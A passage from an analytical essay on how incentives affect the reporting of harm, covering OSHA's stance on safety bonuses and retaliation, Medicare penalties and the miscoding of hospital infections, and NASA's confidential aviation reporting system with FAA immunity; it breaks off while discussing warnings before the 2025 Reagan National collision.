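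In a supporting brief, the National Association of Manufacturers (2019), a builders' association and the Great American Insurance Company argued that incentive programs are not retaliatory in themselves and that OSHA had no authority to ban them. The first point has some merit, because a worker who misses a bonus is no poorer than one whose employer never offered it, and people do not usually call a missed prize a punishment.

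OSHA instead considers whether losing the money would deter a reasonable worker from reporting. A lost $500 bonus is then no different from a $500 fine, since both leave a worker who reports an injury $500 poorer than one who hides it. The business groups' claim that bonuses prevent injuries could be true without resolving OSHA's concern, because a bonus might prevent some injuries and lead workers to hide others. An insurer saves money whether injuries are prevented or hidden, as long as the hidden ones never become claims.

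The Oklahoma court dismissed the case in March 2024 without deciding either side's request for summary judgment, and gave the business groups 45 days to file a new complaint. On May 29 it entered judgment for the government, according to docket entries in Law360's *National Turkey Federation*. The ban on retaliation had survived more than seven years of litigation, but OSHA had changed its interpretation of the ban long before the case ended.

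### Bonuses with precautions

The change began with the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). In August 2017, *Revised VPP Policy Memorandum #5* (Galassi, 2017) dropped the policy against rate-based incentive programs at VPP sites. Employers could now have these incentive programs if they could show what precautions they took to keep them from discouraging reporting.

OSHA adopted a similar position for employers generally in October 2018. Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, said that an employer may withhold a prize or bonus because of a reported injury as long as it takes adequate precautions to ensure that employees feel free to report. Simply telling workers that they may report without retaliation might not be enough, especially if reporting would cost them a substantial reward. Stille gave three examples of what an employer could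 add:

- rewards for identifying unsafe conditions
- training for all employees on their right to report and the employer's policy against retaliation
- a way of accurately evaluating how willing employees are to report injuries

The memo doesn't say whether an employer needs all three. Inspectors must consult OSHA's national enforcement office before citing an employer over a bonus or a drug test. Employers may test for drugs to investigate the cause of an accident, but they should test everyone whose conduct could have contributed, including people who were not hurt.

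Occupational Health & Safety's *Incentive Federation Welcomes New OSHA Clarification* (2018) reports that the incentive industry was pleased with the memo. Former OSHA officials were unhappy with it. Barab, in *OSHA weakens workers' protections against retaliation for reporting injuries*, quotes David Michaels, who ran OSHA under President Obama: "No one avoids getting hurt simply to get a prize." Michaels thought workers needed safe workplaces, not bonuses. He is probably right that a prize does little for someone working beside an unguarded machine, but his claim is too broad, since some studies have found that rewards improve safe behavior.

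To illustrate his own objection, Barab imagines a worker who cuts his hand the day before a drawing for a riding mower. The worker fears his coworkers will lose the prize if he reports the injury, so he hides his hand in his pocket and tells an urgent care clinic that he hurt it while working on his car. Barab argues that even if OSHA discovered why the man had lied, the employer would be safe from a citation as long as it had held a training session on reporting or rewarded workers for attending safety meetings.

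The memo does not go quite that far, because the precautions have to be adequate and Stille says only that measures like these would "likely" counterbalance the effect of a bonus. If workers were clearly still hiding injuries, OSHA could argue that the employer's precautions had failed. But it would need evidence of the hidden injuries, and inspectors would have to consult the national office before bringing such a case.

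Barab also thought the memo made retaliation harder to prove. Stille writes that an employer breaks the rule only if it acts to penalize a worker for reporting, rather than for the legitimate purpose of promoting safety. Most employers with bonuses could sincerely claim that purpose. But the memo also allows rate-based programs only if employers do not run them in a way that discourages reporting, and a well-meant bonus can discourage it. Stille does not explain which test should prevail in that case.

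### A lost $500 bonus

Suppose an employer promises each member of a ten-person crew $500 if nobody has a recordable injury for three months. One worker cuts a hand, needs stitches and reports it, so the employer pays nobody. The report costs the injured worker $500 and the other nine a total of $4,500.

| | March 2012 | May and October 2016 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is withholding the bonus unlawful? | Possibly, if losing $500 might deter a reasonable worker from reporting | Probably | Not if the employer has taken adequate precautions |
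| Does OSHA need a complaint? | Yes, within 30 days | No | No, but inspectors must consult the national office |
| What could the employer safely do? | Offer a much smaller prize, or reward safety activities | Pay the $500 for following specific safety rules, whether or not anyone reports an injury | Keep the bonus and add measures such as hazard rewards, reporting training and checks on willingness to report |

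Under the 2012 memo, the size of the bonus and the effect on the crew would both strengthen the injured worker's case. But the worker would have to file a complaint, and a worker worried about coworkers' reactions to the report might not want to prolong the dispute.

Under the 2016 reading, OSHA would have an even stronger case than in Dougherty's example. In a crew of ten, a raffle for one $500 gift card is worth an average of $50 to each worker, while this employer withheld $500 from every worker. OSHA could require the employer to pay the crew $5,000 and change the policy.

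However, a worker deciding whether to report an injury could not count on OSHA to restore the bonus. If OSHA did so in one case out of a hundred, the expected loss from reporting would fall only from $500 to $495. The rule could have a much larger effect if it led employers to drop such bonuses before anyone got hurt.

Under the 2018 memo, the employer could add all three of Stille's measures and still withhold the money. The crew would still lose $5,000 if the cut were reported, even after extra training. The training might help if workers are mainly afraid of losing their jobs. Rewards for pointing out hazards could also get a dangerous machine fixed before it causes an injury that workers might hide.

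Stille's third measure may be the most useful. If half the workers say in an anonymous survey that they would hide a cut to save the bonus, the employer knows not to trust its log. But an employer that benefits from a clean log may not want to run the survey, and the memo does not specify how to measure willingness to report or what result would be good enough.

### The position in late 2026

OSHA still appears to hold its 2018 interpretation. In May 2026, the compliance publisher J. J. Keller was presenting Stille's memo as the agency's guidance. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* (2026) lists new procedures for handling retaliation complaints among OSHA's rulemaking plans for 2026, but such procedures don't determine which bonuses are lawful.

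An employer under federal OSHA can therefore offer a bonus for an injury-free period and withhold it after a report, if it takes adequate precautions. About half the states enforce their own workplace safety standards under OSHA-approved plans. Workers can still complain under section 11(c). Stille's memo interprets the 2016 regulation and does not list the 2012 memo on section 11(c) among the documents it supersedes, although it does override any conflicting guidance. A worker who lost a large bonus might still have a case, but OSHA would have to be willing to pursue it.

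OSHA has not changed the text of its ban on retaliation since 2016, but it has changed its interpretation. It first treated most withheld bonuses as violations, then issued a memo allowing employers to withhold them if they take precautions. A future administration could reverse that with another memo. An employer who wants a bonus program to last for many years would be safer rewarding specific safe practices, which OSHA has accepted under every interpretation.

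The legal history does not show whether any of these changes affected reporting. Finding out would require checking how many citations OSHA issued under the provision and how recorded injuries changed after 2016 and 2018. If the strict reading led employers to drop bonuses that had been suppressing reports, recorded minor injuries should have risen after enforcement began in December 2016, and recorded severe injuries should have changed little. Some of that rise might have disappeared after October 2018.

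Such an effect could easily go unnoticed in national figures. Suppose the 22 percent of manufacturers that had rate-based programs in GAO's survey accounted for 22 percent of manufacturing injuries, and their bonuses had cut reports by a fifth. Even if all of them dropped the bonuses at once, recorded injuries in manufacturing would rise by less than 5 percent. Part of that rise could also have been hidden because the same 2016 rule gave employers a new reason to underreport, since OSHA planned to publish their figures.

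The sites in the Voluntary Protection Programs might provide a better test. Some had to stop offering their bonuses after June 2011, while others had never offered any. Researchers could compare how minor and severe injuries changed in the two groups, ideally using medical records as well as the employers' logs.

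## Medicare payment penalties and hospital-acquired conditions

Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals a set amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnoses. Before October 2008, an infection caught in the hospital could move the stay into a higher-paying category, so the hospital could earn more when its own care had gone wrong. Medicare has since introduced two penalties, both of which depend on harms that hospitals themselves have to detect and record.

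The first penalty withholds the extra payment for treating certain conditions that patients acquire in the hospital. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applies it to conditions that are expensive or common, that would otherwise raise the payment, and that hospitals could reasonably have prevented (CMS, 2012). Suppose Medicare pays $10,000 for an operation and $14,000 if the patient also has a serious infection. If the patient caught the infection in the hospital, Medicare now pays $10,000. But if the patient has another complication that justifies the higher payment, the hospital still gets $14,000.

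The second penalty, the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, began in October 2014. CMS scores hospitals on several infections and other complications, then cuts Medicare payments to the worst-scoring quarter by 1 percent for a year. A hospital with $80 million in affected payments loses $800,000, even if it barely falls into the worst quarter. Because the program ranks hospitals against each other, about a quarter of them lose money every year, however much they all improve.

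A hospital can report an infection and still avoid the first penalty by recording that the patient arrived with it. For each diagnosis on a claim, a hospital employee called a coder enters Y if the condition was present on admission, N if it was not, U if the records are insufficient to tell, and W if the clinician cannot tell. Medicare pays extra for conditions marked Y or W but not for those marked N or U, so a hospital that changes an N to a Y keeps the extra payment.

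### Infection rates after 2008

*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether withholding payment reduced infections, using data from 398 hospitals and health systems from January 2006 to March 2011. The study compared two kinds of infection that the policy covered, bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) and urinary infections from catheters, with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy did not cover.

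Rates of all three infections had been declining long before the policy began in October 2008, and the policy had no detectable effect on them. Adjusted for the earlier trends, the ratio of the infection rate after the policy to the rate before it was 1.00 for bloodstream infections, 1.03 for urinary infections and 0.99 for pneumonia, none significantly different from 1. A simple comparison of average rates before and after the policy began would have made the existing decline look like an effect of the policy.

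The infection counts came from a surveillance network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Medicare did not use them to decide which claims to pay, so hospitals had less reason to distort them than to distort their billing codes. If the policy had led hospitals to prevent more infections or to look for them less, the counts should have fallen faster than before, but they did not. Lee and colleagues therefore found no sign of prevention, and their results give no sign of suppression in the surveillance data either.

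### Infections recorded as present on admission

The billing codes look less reliable. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2019) compared Medicare claims from 2009 and 2010 in eight states with strict rules on reporting harm, including New York and Florida, with claims from the rest of the country. For each event, the eight states required at least two of three details that make a false report easier to catch: a number identifying the patient's records, a full description and the cause.

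After adjusting for patients' health and other differences, Bastani and colleagues found that hospitals in the eight states recorded about 1.2 fewer infections per 1,000 stays as present on admission and about 0.5 more as hospital-acquired.

Differences in quality of care or patient health do not easily explain this pattern. Hospitals in the eight states did better on most measures of quality, including prompt removal of urinary catheters after surgery, so they should have had fewer hospital-acquired infections to record. They also seemed better at completing urgent tasks on time, which should have helped them find more infections at admission. Sicker patients in the other states could explain more infections at admission, but those patients should also have caught more infections in the hospital.

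That last step assumes that patients who are prone to arriving with an infection are also prone to catching one in the hospital. If nursing homes in some states use more catheters, their residents may arrive with more urinary infections without being much more likely to catch another one in the hospital. Bastani and colleagues adjusted for earlier infections and dozens of illnesses, but their estimate of how many infections hospitals miscoded could still be wrong if they failed to measure an important difference between patients.

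On that assumption, hospitals outside the eight states wrongly recorded 10,817 infections a year as present on admission, or 18.5 percent of the 58,520 they recorded that way. The table gives the estimates for each type of infection, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Infection | Miscoded cases per year | Extra cost to Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Central-line bloodstream infection | 1,561 (99–3,023) | $173 million ($2.2 million–$989 million) |
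| Catheter-associated urinary infection | 9,256 (5,871–12,641) | $27 million ($7.0 million–$59.4 million) |

The total cost of about $200 million is far less certain than the number of cases, because most of it comes from a small number of expensive bloodstream infections. The number of cases may be too low, because the calculation assumes that hospitals in the eight stricter states did not miscode any cases.

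Bastani and colleagues did not establish that hospitals miscoded infections to get paid. They compared states at a single point in time, and strict rules could reduce careless coding as well as deter dishonest coding. They also spoke to 17 staff at a major hospital, who described several innocent sources of error. Coders have no medical training and rely on doctors' notes, which are often sparse. MDedge reports that nurses' notes tend to be more accurate about these infections, but coders don't use them for billing. Some doctors also prescribe antibiotics without ordering the test that would confirm an infection.

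Carelessness alone would probably make a hospital look worse than it is, though. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with an infection, 100 catch one in the hospital, and coders get 10 percent of each group wrong. They then record 910 infections as present on admission and 190 as hospital-acquired, almost double the true number. Bastani and colleagues instead found errors that favored hospitals. One possible reason is that many hospitals use billing software that fills in the higher-paying diagnosis, and a coder who is unsure can leave it there. This can happen without anyone deciding to cheat, and the hospital has little financial reason to fix the software.

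Two reviews of medical records seem to disagree about how common the problem is. University of Michigan researchers checked 80 records of catheter-associated urinary infections and found that coders had wrongly marked 18 (22.5 percent) as present on admission. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found a much lower error rate in *Assessment of Hospital Reporting of Present on Admission Indicators on Medicare Claims* (2012). Reviewers checked 5,491 codes on 698 claims and judged only 3 percent to be wrong.

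Both could be right. The inspector general's reviewers checked every diagnosis on each claim, including long-standing illnesses such as diabetes, where the code usually doesn't affect payment. Nearly a third of the errors they found involved the rules on which diagnoses need no code. The claims were also from October 2008 discharges, the first month of the nonpayment policy, when hospitals had had little time to respond to it.

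The rule also affects when hospitals look for infections. An infection generally counts as present on admission if the hospital finds it within about 48 hours. The hospital that Bastani and colleagues visited encouraged doctors to test every new patient, which protects it from blame for infections patients already had. A hospital concerned only with its payments would test thoroughly on the first day and as little as possible after the second day.

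### Hospitals that look harder for blood clots

The clearest evidence on detection comes from research on blood clots that form in the veins after surgery and can be fatal if they reach the lungs. Many cause few symptoms, and doctors need a scan to confirm them. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) examined Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 and 2010. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each hospital scanned patients for clots.

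When hospitals were divided into four equal groups by how often they scanned patients, the rate of recorded clots, adjusted for patients' risk, rose from each group to the next. The group that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the group that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000.

Hospitals that seemed better in other ways had worse clot records. Bilimoria and colleagues scored hospitals on features such as size, accreditation and participation in quality programs. The top quarter gave the recommended preventive treatment 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the bottom quarter, but recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8.

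More scanning raises d, the share of incidents detected, in the identity R = N × d × r. Suppose that at a vigilant hospital 10 in every 1,000 surgical patients develop a clot, and doctors find 90 percent of them. At a careless hospital 15 in every 1,000 develop one, and doctors find 40 percent. The vigilant hospital records 9 clots per 1,000 patients and the careless one records 6. To get the better score while detecting the same share of clots, the vigilant hospital would have to reduce its real rate to below 6.7 per 1,000, less than half the careless hospital's rate. It could also get the better score by scanning fewer patients, which would save money, but some patients with dangerous clots would then go untreated.

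Hospitals with more clots have more reason to scan, so the association could partly run the other way, and risk adjustment based on billing data may not fully correct for that. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, repeated the comparison with clinical records and more detailed adjustment. Scanning was still the dominant influence on hospitals' clot rates, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with them.

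More scanning is not always better care, either. The hospitals that scanned least recorded about 16 clots per 100 scans, and those that scanned most recorded about 8. These ratios are rough because some patients have several scans, but they suggest that the hospitals that scanned most were scanning people with less obvious symptoms. Some of the extra clots they found may have been small ones that would have dissolved without treatment. A low clot rate could therefore result from good prevention, poor detection or sensible restraint in scanning.

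Both studies show that the measure depends heavily on how thoroughly a hospital looks for clots. Neither shows that hospitals reduced scanning to protect their income, and the claims data Bilimoria and colleagues used predate the 1 percent penalty. CMS later included the clot measure, Patient Safety Indicator 12, in the composite score it uses for that penalty. *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care* describes continuing concern about the measure's accuracy and about the effect of scanning.

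### Harm that hospitals miss

Hospitals also run internal systems in which staff report harm to patients. These reports do not directly determine Medicare payments, so they give some idea of how much harm goes unrecorded even without a penalty. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined harm that reviewers had found in the medical records of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Investigators asked the hospitals whether staff had reported this harm and estimated that they had reported only 14 percent of it.

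Hospital administrators said that staff had not recognized 62 percent of all the events as something to report, and had failed to report another 25 percent that were of a kind they usually reported. Fear of punishment was not the administrators' main explanation. Of 40 reports in the sample, 28 led to an investigation but only five to a change in policy.

The HHS inspector general repeated the study with patients from October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49 percent of the events, and investigators could not tell whether they had captured another 16 percent, so the share captured was between 35 and 51 percent. The rise from 14 percent may not mean that staff became much better at reporting,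 because the later study also counted events that hospitals found through other methods, such as reviews of medical records and real-time monitoring.

The later study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. The severity test may therefore work poorly in hospitals, where staff may attribute a patient's death or a serious infection to the illness or a known risk of treatment.

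Hospitals often failed to report harm to the authorities even when they knew about it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals had captured 94 harm events in its sample. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these, but they reported five. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because staff considered it present on admission, although reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after the patient arrived. HHS OIG thought confusion about the rules had probably contributed to the underreporting. Fifteen events are too few to give a reliable national rate.

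### The case for the penalties

The best argument for the nonpayment policy is that hospitals could profit from infections. One study that Bastani and colleagues cite found that a hospital's margin on an intensive care patient could rise more than eightfold if the patient caught an infection. Medicare had good reason to stop paying extra for these infections, whether or not hospitals then became safer. The policy also gave hospitals a reason to record when an infection began, which is useful information if they record it honestly.

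There is some evidence that penalties can reduce recorded harm. Slawomirski, Otahal and colleagues (2025) report this association in *Financial penalty associated with a decline in hospital-acquired complications in Australia*, though they describe the wider evidence on paying hospitals for safety as inconclusive. Australian hospitals code these complications themselves, so changes in coding could account for part of the decline.

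Harm to Medicare patients changed little by a measure that hospitals do not control. Reviewers working for the inspector general found harm to 27 percent of Medicare patients in October 2008 and 25 percent in October 2018. With fewer than 800 patients in each sample, chance could easily produce a difference of two percentage points. The penalties cover only some kinds of harm, so they could have reduced those kinds without much effect on the total. The reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43 percent of the harm events in 2018 (HHS OIG, 2022).

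CMS has also tried to base the penalties on better data. For infections, the 1 percent penalty uses reports to the CDC's surveillance network, which has standard definitions, instead of billing codes, so changing an N to a Y does not remove an infection from that part of the score. But the hospital still has to look for the infection and report it. In 2015 CMS and the CDC reminded hospitals to follow the definitions, after concerns that some were not reporting infections. Hospitals reported four of the nine infections in the 2025 memorandum's sample that they had captured and should have reported to the network.

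Another approach is to reward hospitals for what they do to prevent harm, much as behavior-based programs reward workers. Most blood clot measures already work this way, according to a 2024 review led by Kolbusz of the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor. A hospital can't improve its score on such a measure by doing fewer scans. But in the study by Bilimoria and colleagues, the best and worst quarters of hospitals differed by only about two percentage points in how often they gave preventive treatment, so it is hard to tell from the measure which hospitals are safer.

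Checking the records may be more useful than raising the penalty. Bastani and colleagues recommend auditing hospitals with suspicious coding patterns and requiring details like those that the eight stricter states collected. In their data, having a state reporting system made no significant difference to how hospitals coded infections, but requiring information that identified the patient was associated with less miscoding. An auditor can use a patient's record number to look up when the infection began.

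Federal oversight has not moved far in that direction. In 2025 the HHS inspector general recommended that CMS have hospital inspectors prioritize the existing requirement that hospitals track and analyze patient harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not carried out the recommendation when the inspector general closed it that November.

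## Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on a night approach, narrowly missed the mountain, and realized what had happened only after landing. The United pilots told their company, which had recently started an internal reporting program, and United warned its other pilots. NASA's *ASRS*, a history of the reporting system that followed, explains that United had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

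The United crew reported the near miss, and the company acted on the report. Nobody at United hid anything, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a national reporting program in spring 1975. It offered to waive penalties for people who promptly reported an incident, with exceptions such as crimes and accidents. Few people used it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces distrust of the FAA partly to the agency's study of near midair collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s. Pilots and others who contributed to the study believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data.

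The FAA then asked NASA, which did aviation research but could not fine anyone or suspend a license, to receive the reports. NASA took over in April 1976, and the program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Organizations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners agreed to recommend it to their members after the FAA accepted some changes, including removing airline names from the database.

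According to Eisenbraun, reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. He takes this to confirm that immunity was critical, but the FAA's own program had also offered to waive penalties. The main changes were that NASA received the reports and that the unions and associations supported the system. The rise is therefore better evidence that people need to trust whoever receives their reports. It doesn't show how much they would have reported to NASA without the waiver.

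### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer misreads a clearance and climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude. She fills in a NASA form, on paper or online. She ticks boxes about the aircraft, weather and airspace, and describes the incident in her own words. Her name, address and telephone number go on a separate part of the form called the identification strip.

To qualify for protection from a penalty, she has to send the form within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have. The later deadline helps people like the United crew, who discovered their mistake only afterward. NASA stamps the strip with the date and mails it back as a receipt. It keeps no copy, so if the FAA later brings a case, she has to produce the strip herself.

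Two experts screen each report within three days, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation by the system's director. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents. The FAA also receives these reports, and NASA leaves the names in them. The form carries a warning not to use it to report crimes or accidents.

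An analyst may telephone the first officer for more detail, but only before returning the strip, because afterward NASA no longer knows who she is. In 1979 about 16 percent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters. The analyst also de-identifies the report by removing anything that would show who made it or which company it concerns, and by making the date and time less precise. If a controller or another pilot has reported the same event, analysts match the accounts.

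The analysts do not investigate whether the first officer's account is true. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an earlier description by Reynard, a former director, says analysts may not check a report by contacting other people. They classify what went wrong and what kept the incident from becoming an accident.

If a reported problem looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to someone who can fix it. NASA had issued more than 6,800 alerts and notices by 2021. Eisenbraun describes an early case that resembled TWA 514. A pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night was told he could descend to 3,500 feet, and then followed a controller's directions toward high ground. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which then changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

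The de-identified report also goes into a public database, which people search more than 21,000 times a year, and may appear in NASA's monthly newsletter, so pilots at any airline can read about the mistake. Because the report no longer names the first officer's airline, nobody can use the database to rank airlines by their number of incidents or pay them for having few, and her employer has no clean ASRS record to protect.

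### Waiving a penalty

The FAA may not use ASRS reports as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It also offers reporters limited immunity from penalties when it learns of a violation from another source, such as radar or a passenger's complaint.

The current terms of the immunity are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a pilot's certificate if:

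- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they reported to NASA in time

The FAA can still officially find that the person broke a rule. That finding counts as a previous violation, so the person cannot claim the waiver again for five years.

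The waiver doesn't pay pilots for having few reports or for describing their mistakes. Pilots benefit from reporting because it can spare them a penalty. Suppose a suspension would cost the first officer $10,000 in lost pay, and there is a 5 percent chance that the FAA will learn of her error from someone else. If she stays silent, her expected loss is $500. If she qualifies for the waiver, reporting removes that expected loss and takes only her time. It also doesn't make the FAA more likely to find out, because NASA keeps her identity secret.

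A pilot with a clean-record bonus would lose money by reporting an incident. OSHA's ban on retaliation also protects people who report, but it applies after an employer has punished someone, whereas a pilot can check the FAA's terms before filing a report.

The waiver is worth little if nobody else is likely to notice the error. With a 0.1 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty in this example is only $10. People then need another reason to report, such as wanting a confusing chart corrected. Many apparently have one, since a late-1970s study cited by Eisenbraun found that only about 3 percent of reports concerned matters the FAA was trying to enforce. But some of the other reporters may have filed in case the FAA took action against them.

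Reynard thought a reporting system could succeed without waiving penalties, but not without a promise not to use reports as evidence. He saw that promise as closely connected to confidentiality, and believed nobody in aviation had seriously challenged either. But the waiver of penalties nearly ended in 1979.

### Does the waiver excuse carelessness?

Immunity can weaken the incentive to avoid mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell's self-reporting scheme avoids this because people who confess still pay a penalty. The first officer in the example only has to fill in a form, so her expected penalty for a careless error falls from $500 to zero.

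Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, made a similar argument in March 1979, when he proposed to end the waiver. At the time, one person's report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to take another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of immunity. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

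The airline's advice may have been cynical, but it would also have produced many reports of near misses, which the system was designed to collect.

Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the damage to enforcement. He found that about 28 percent of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report, and he blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40 percent. Defenders of the waiver admitted that some people abused it, but said none of the abuses had involved an accident, injury or death.

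The two sides compromised. From July 1979, the waiver covered only the person who filed the report, and that person had to prove they had filed it. The FAA could still investigate and record a violation, and pilots could not use the waiver repeatedly. Reynard thought that keeping the original, broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program.

The immunity excludes deliberate violations, which also limits how much it weakens deterrence, since pilots do not misread clearances on purpose. But they can decide how carefully to check a clearance, and the threat of a suspension may make them check it again. Neither side seems to have measured whether pilots with immunity became more careless.

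### Do people report more when they are protected?

The FAA had already tried removing immunity, about a year into a program for reporting near misses between aircraft that ran from 1968 to 1971. Eisenbraun writes that reports then fell dramatically and that the FAA abandoned the program because it received too few to be useful. The timing supports the case for immunity, but Eisenbraun gives no figures, and the account comes from congressional testimony by a supporter of the waiver.

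Reporting to ASRS has increased greatly since the system began. Its designers expected about 2,000 reports a year, and in its first three years it received more than 5,000. Reynard counted more than 297,000 reports in the first 19 years, and NASA processed the 500,000th shortly before the system's 25th anniversary in April 2001. These two totals imply roughly 34,000 reports a year in the late 1990s. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* now gives the total as over 2 million.

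Protection probably made this growth possible but can't explain all of it, because the FAA has offered protection since the beginning and narrowed it in 1979. More people fly, more of them know about the system, and online forms are easier to file. Airlines also run their own protected reporting programs and forward many of the reports to NASA, so a single report can now enter both systems.

The 1979 compromise made the immunity less generous, which may have increased the number of reports. Previously, if two pilots and a controller were involved in an error, one report protected all three. Under the compromise, each had to file. Eisenbraun predicted that this would keep the total up but change what it meant. Three reports about one event may give NASA a better account of it, but they don't show that three dangerous events occurred.

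Michal Tamuz, who studied air safety reporting in the 1980s, found that voluntary reporting increased after the FAA began using computers to detect when aircraft came too close together. The waiver should produce this result, because automatic detection makes the FAA more likely to learn of an error, which makes immunity more valuable. If the chance of discovery in the earlier example rises from 5 to 50 percent, the expected cost of not reporting rises from $500 to $5,000. The increase does not isolate the effect of immunity, because the computers may also have made people aware of errors they would otherwise have missed, or drawn attention to the problem.

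### When controllers gained protection

The FAA later gave air traffic controllers their own program, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which lets them report mistakes without punishment. Rosenkrans (2012) reports in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* that controllers filed far more voluntary reports than before.

The FAA's official count of operational errors, in which a controller fails to keep aircraft the required distance apart, also rose. It increased by 53 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, according to Guzzetti (2012), an official who audited the FAA. CBS News (2011) reported that the head of the FAA, Randy Babbitt, told Congress the rise was due to the new protection for controllers.

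If he was right, the count rose because controllers were reporting a larger share of detected errors (a higher r), and flying was no more dangerous than before. But the FAA had a reason to prefer that explanation to an increase in actual errors.

Some of the increase came from facilities where controllers' willingness to report should have made little difference. At the centers that handle high-altitude traffic, computers had detected errors automatically for years, yet the count still rose 39 percent, from 353 to 489. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded that actual errors had probably increased too.

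The FAA had also changed what it counted as an error. It withdrew permission for some planes to land closer together than normal in California, so 147 landings counted as errors. Jansen (2013) reports that these accounted for 23 percent of the increase.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much better reporting could explain:

| Part of the increase | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centers with automatic detection | 136 | 21% |
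| California landings reclassified as errors | 147 | 23% |
| Everything else, including better reporting | 370 | 57% |
| Total | 653 | 100% |

Better reporting can explain at most about 57 percent of the increase, and only if actual errors did not rise at all outside the high-altitude centers. If actual errors outside those centers also rose by 39 percent, they would account for about 339 of the remaining 370 errors, leaving only 31 for better reporting. The number due to better reporting could be anywhere from about 31 to 370, because errors near airports may not have risen as fast as those at high altitude.

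It is also unclear how the new program would have raised the official count. GAO's *Aviation Safety* shows that ATSAP collected information separately from the systems the FAA used to track incidents. About half of the program's event reports were classified as "unknown," which the DOT Office of Inspector General (2013) took as a sign that the official count might be missing errors. The program may also have encouraged controllers to report through other channels, but its own reports were not automatically counted as official errors.

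Controllers previously had strong reasons not to report their own errors, and nearly 300 facilities near airports relied on them to do so. The increase in voluntary reports is good evidence that protection changed their behavior, but the increase in officially recorded errors is much weaker evidence. If the FAA had attributed that whole increase to better reporting, it could have ignored a real problem.

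### Why reports do not give an incident rate

The FAA advises against using the ASRS database to determine trends, because some people have not heard of the system and others have less reason to report. It also warns that people describe events inaccurately. For example, even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence.

As with an injury log, the number of reports can rise even when there are fewer incidents. The reports are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does. Two accounts of a dangerous instruction at Las Vegas were enough to justify a change, even though NASA could not calculate how often controllers gave it. Reynard found that reports that seemed trivial on their own could reveal an important problem when analysts read them together. More than 70 percent of the reports contained an admission of human error, which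 investigators may struggle to get after an accident because the pilots are dead or afraid of being sued.

Reynard believed the system had prevented accidents and saved lives, but he acknowledged that nobody could document an accident that did not happen. NASA also has no power to make anyone act, so the FAA, the airlines and others decide how to respond. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because doing so could compromise its neutrality and make people less willing to report.

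### The warnings before the 2025 collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on a runway whose approach crossed a helicopter route along the Potomac River. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude over the eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below an airplane on that approach.

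People who worked there knew the danger well. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) testified that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Controllers had filed 520 reports about the airport through ATSAP between 2011 and August 2023, covering all kinds of safety concerns.

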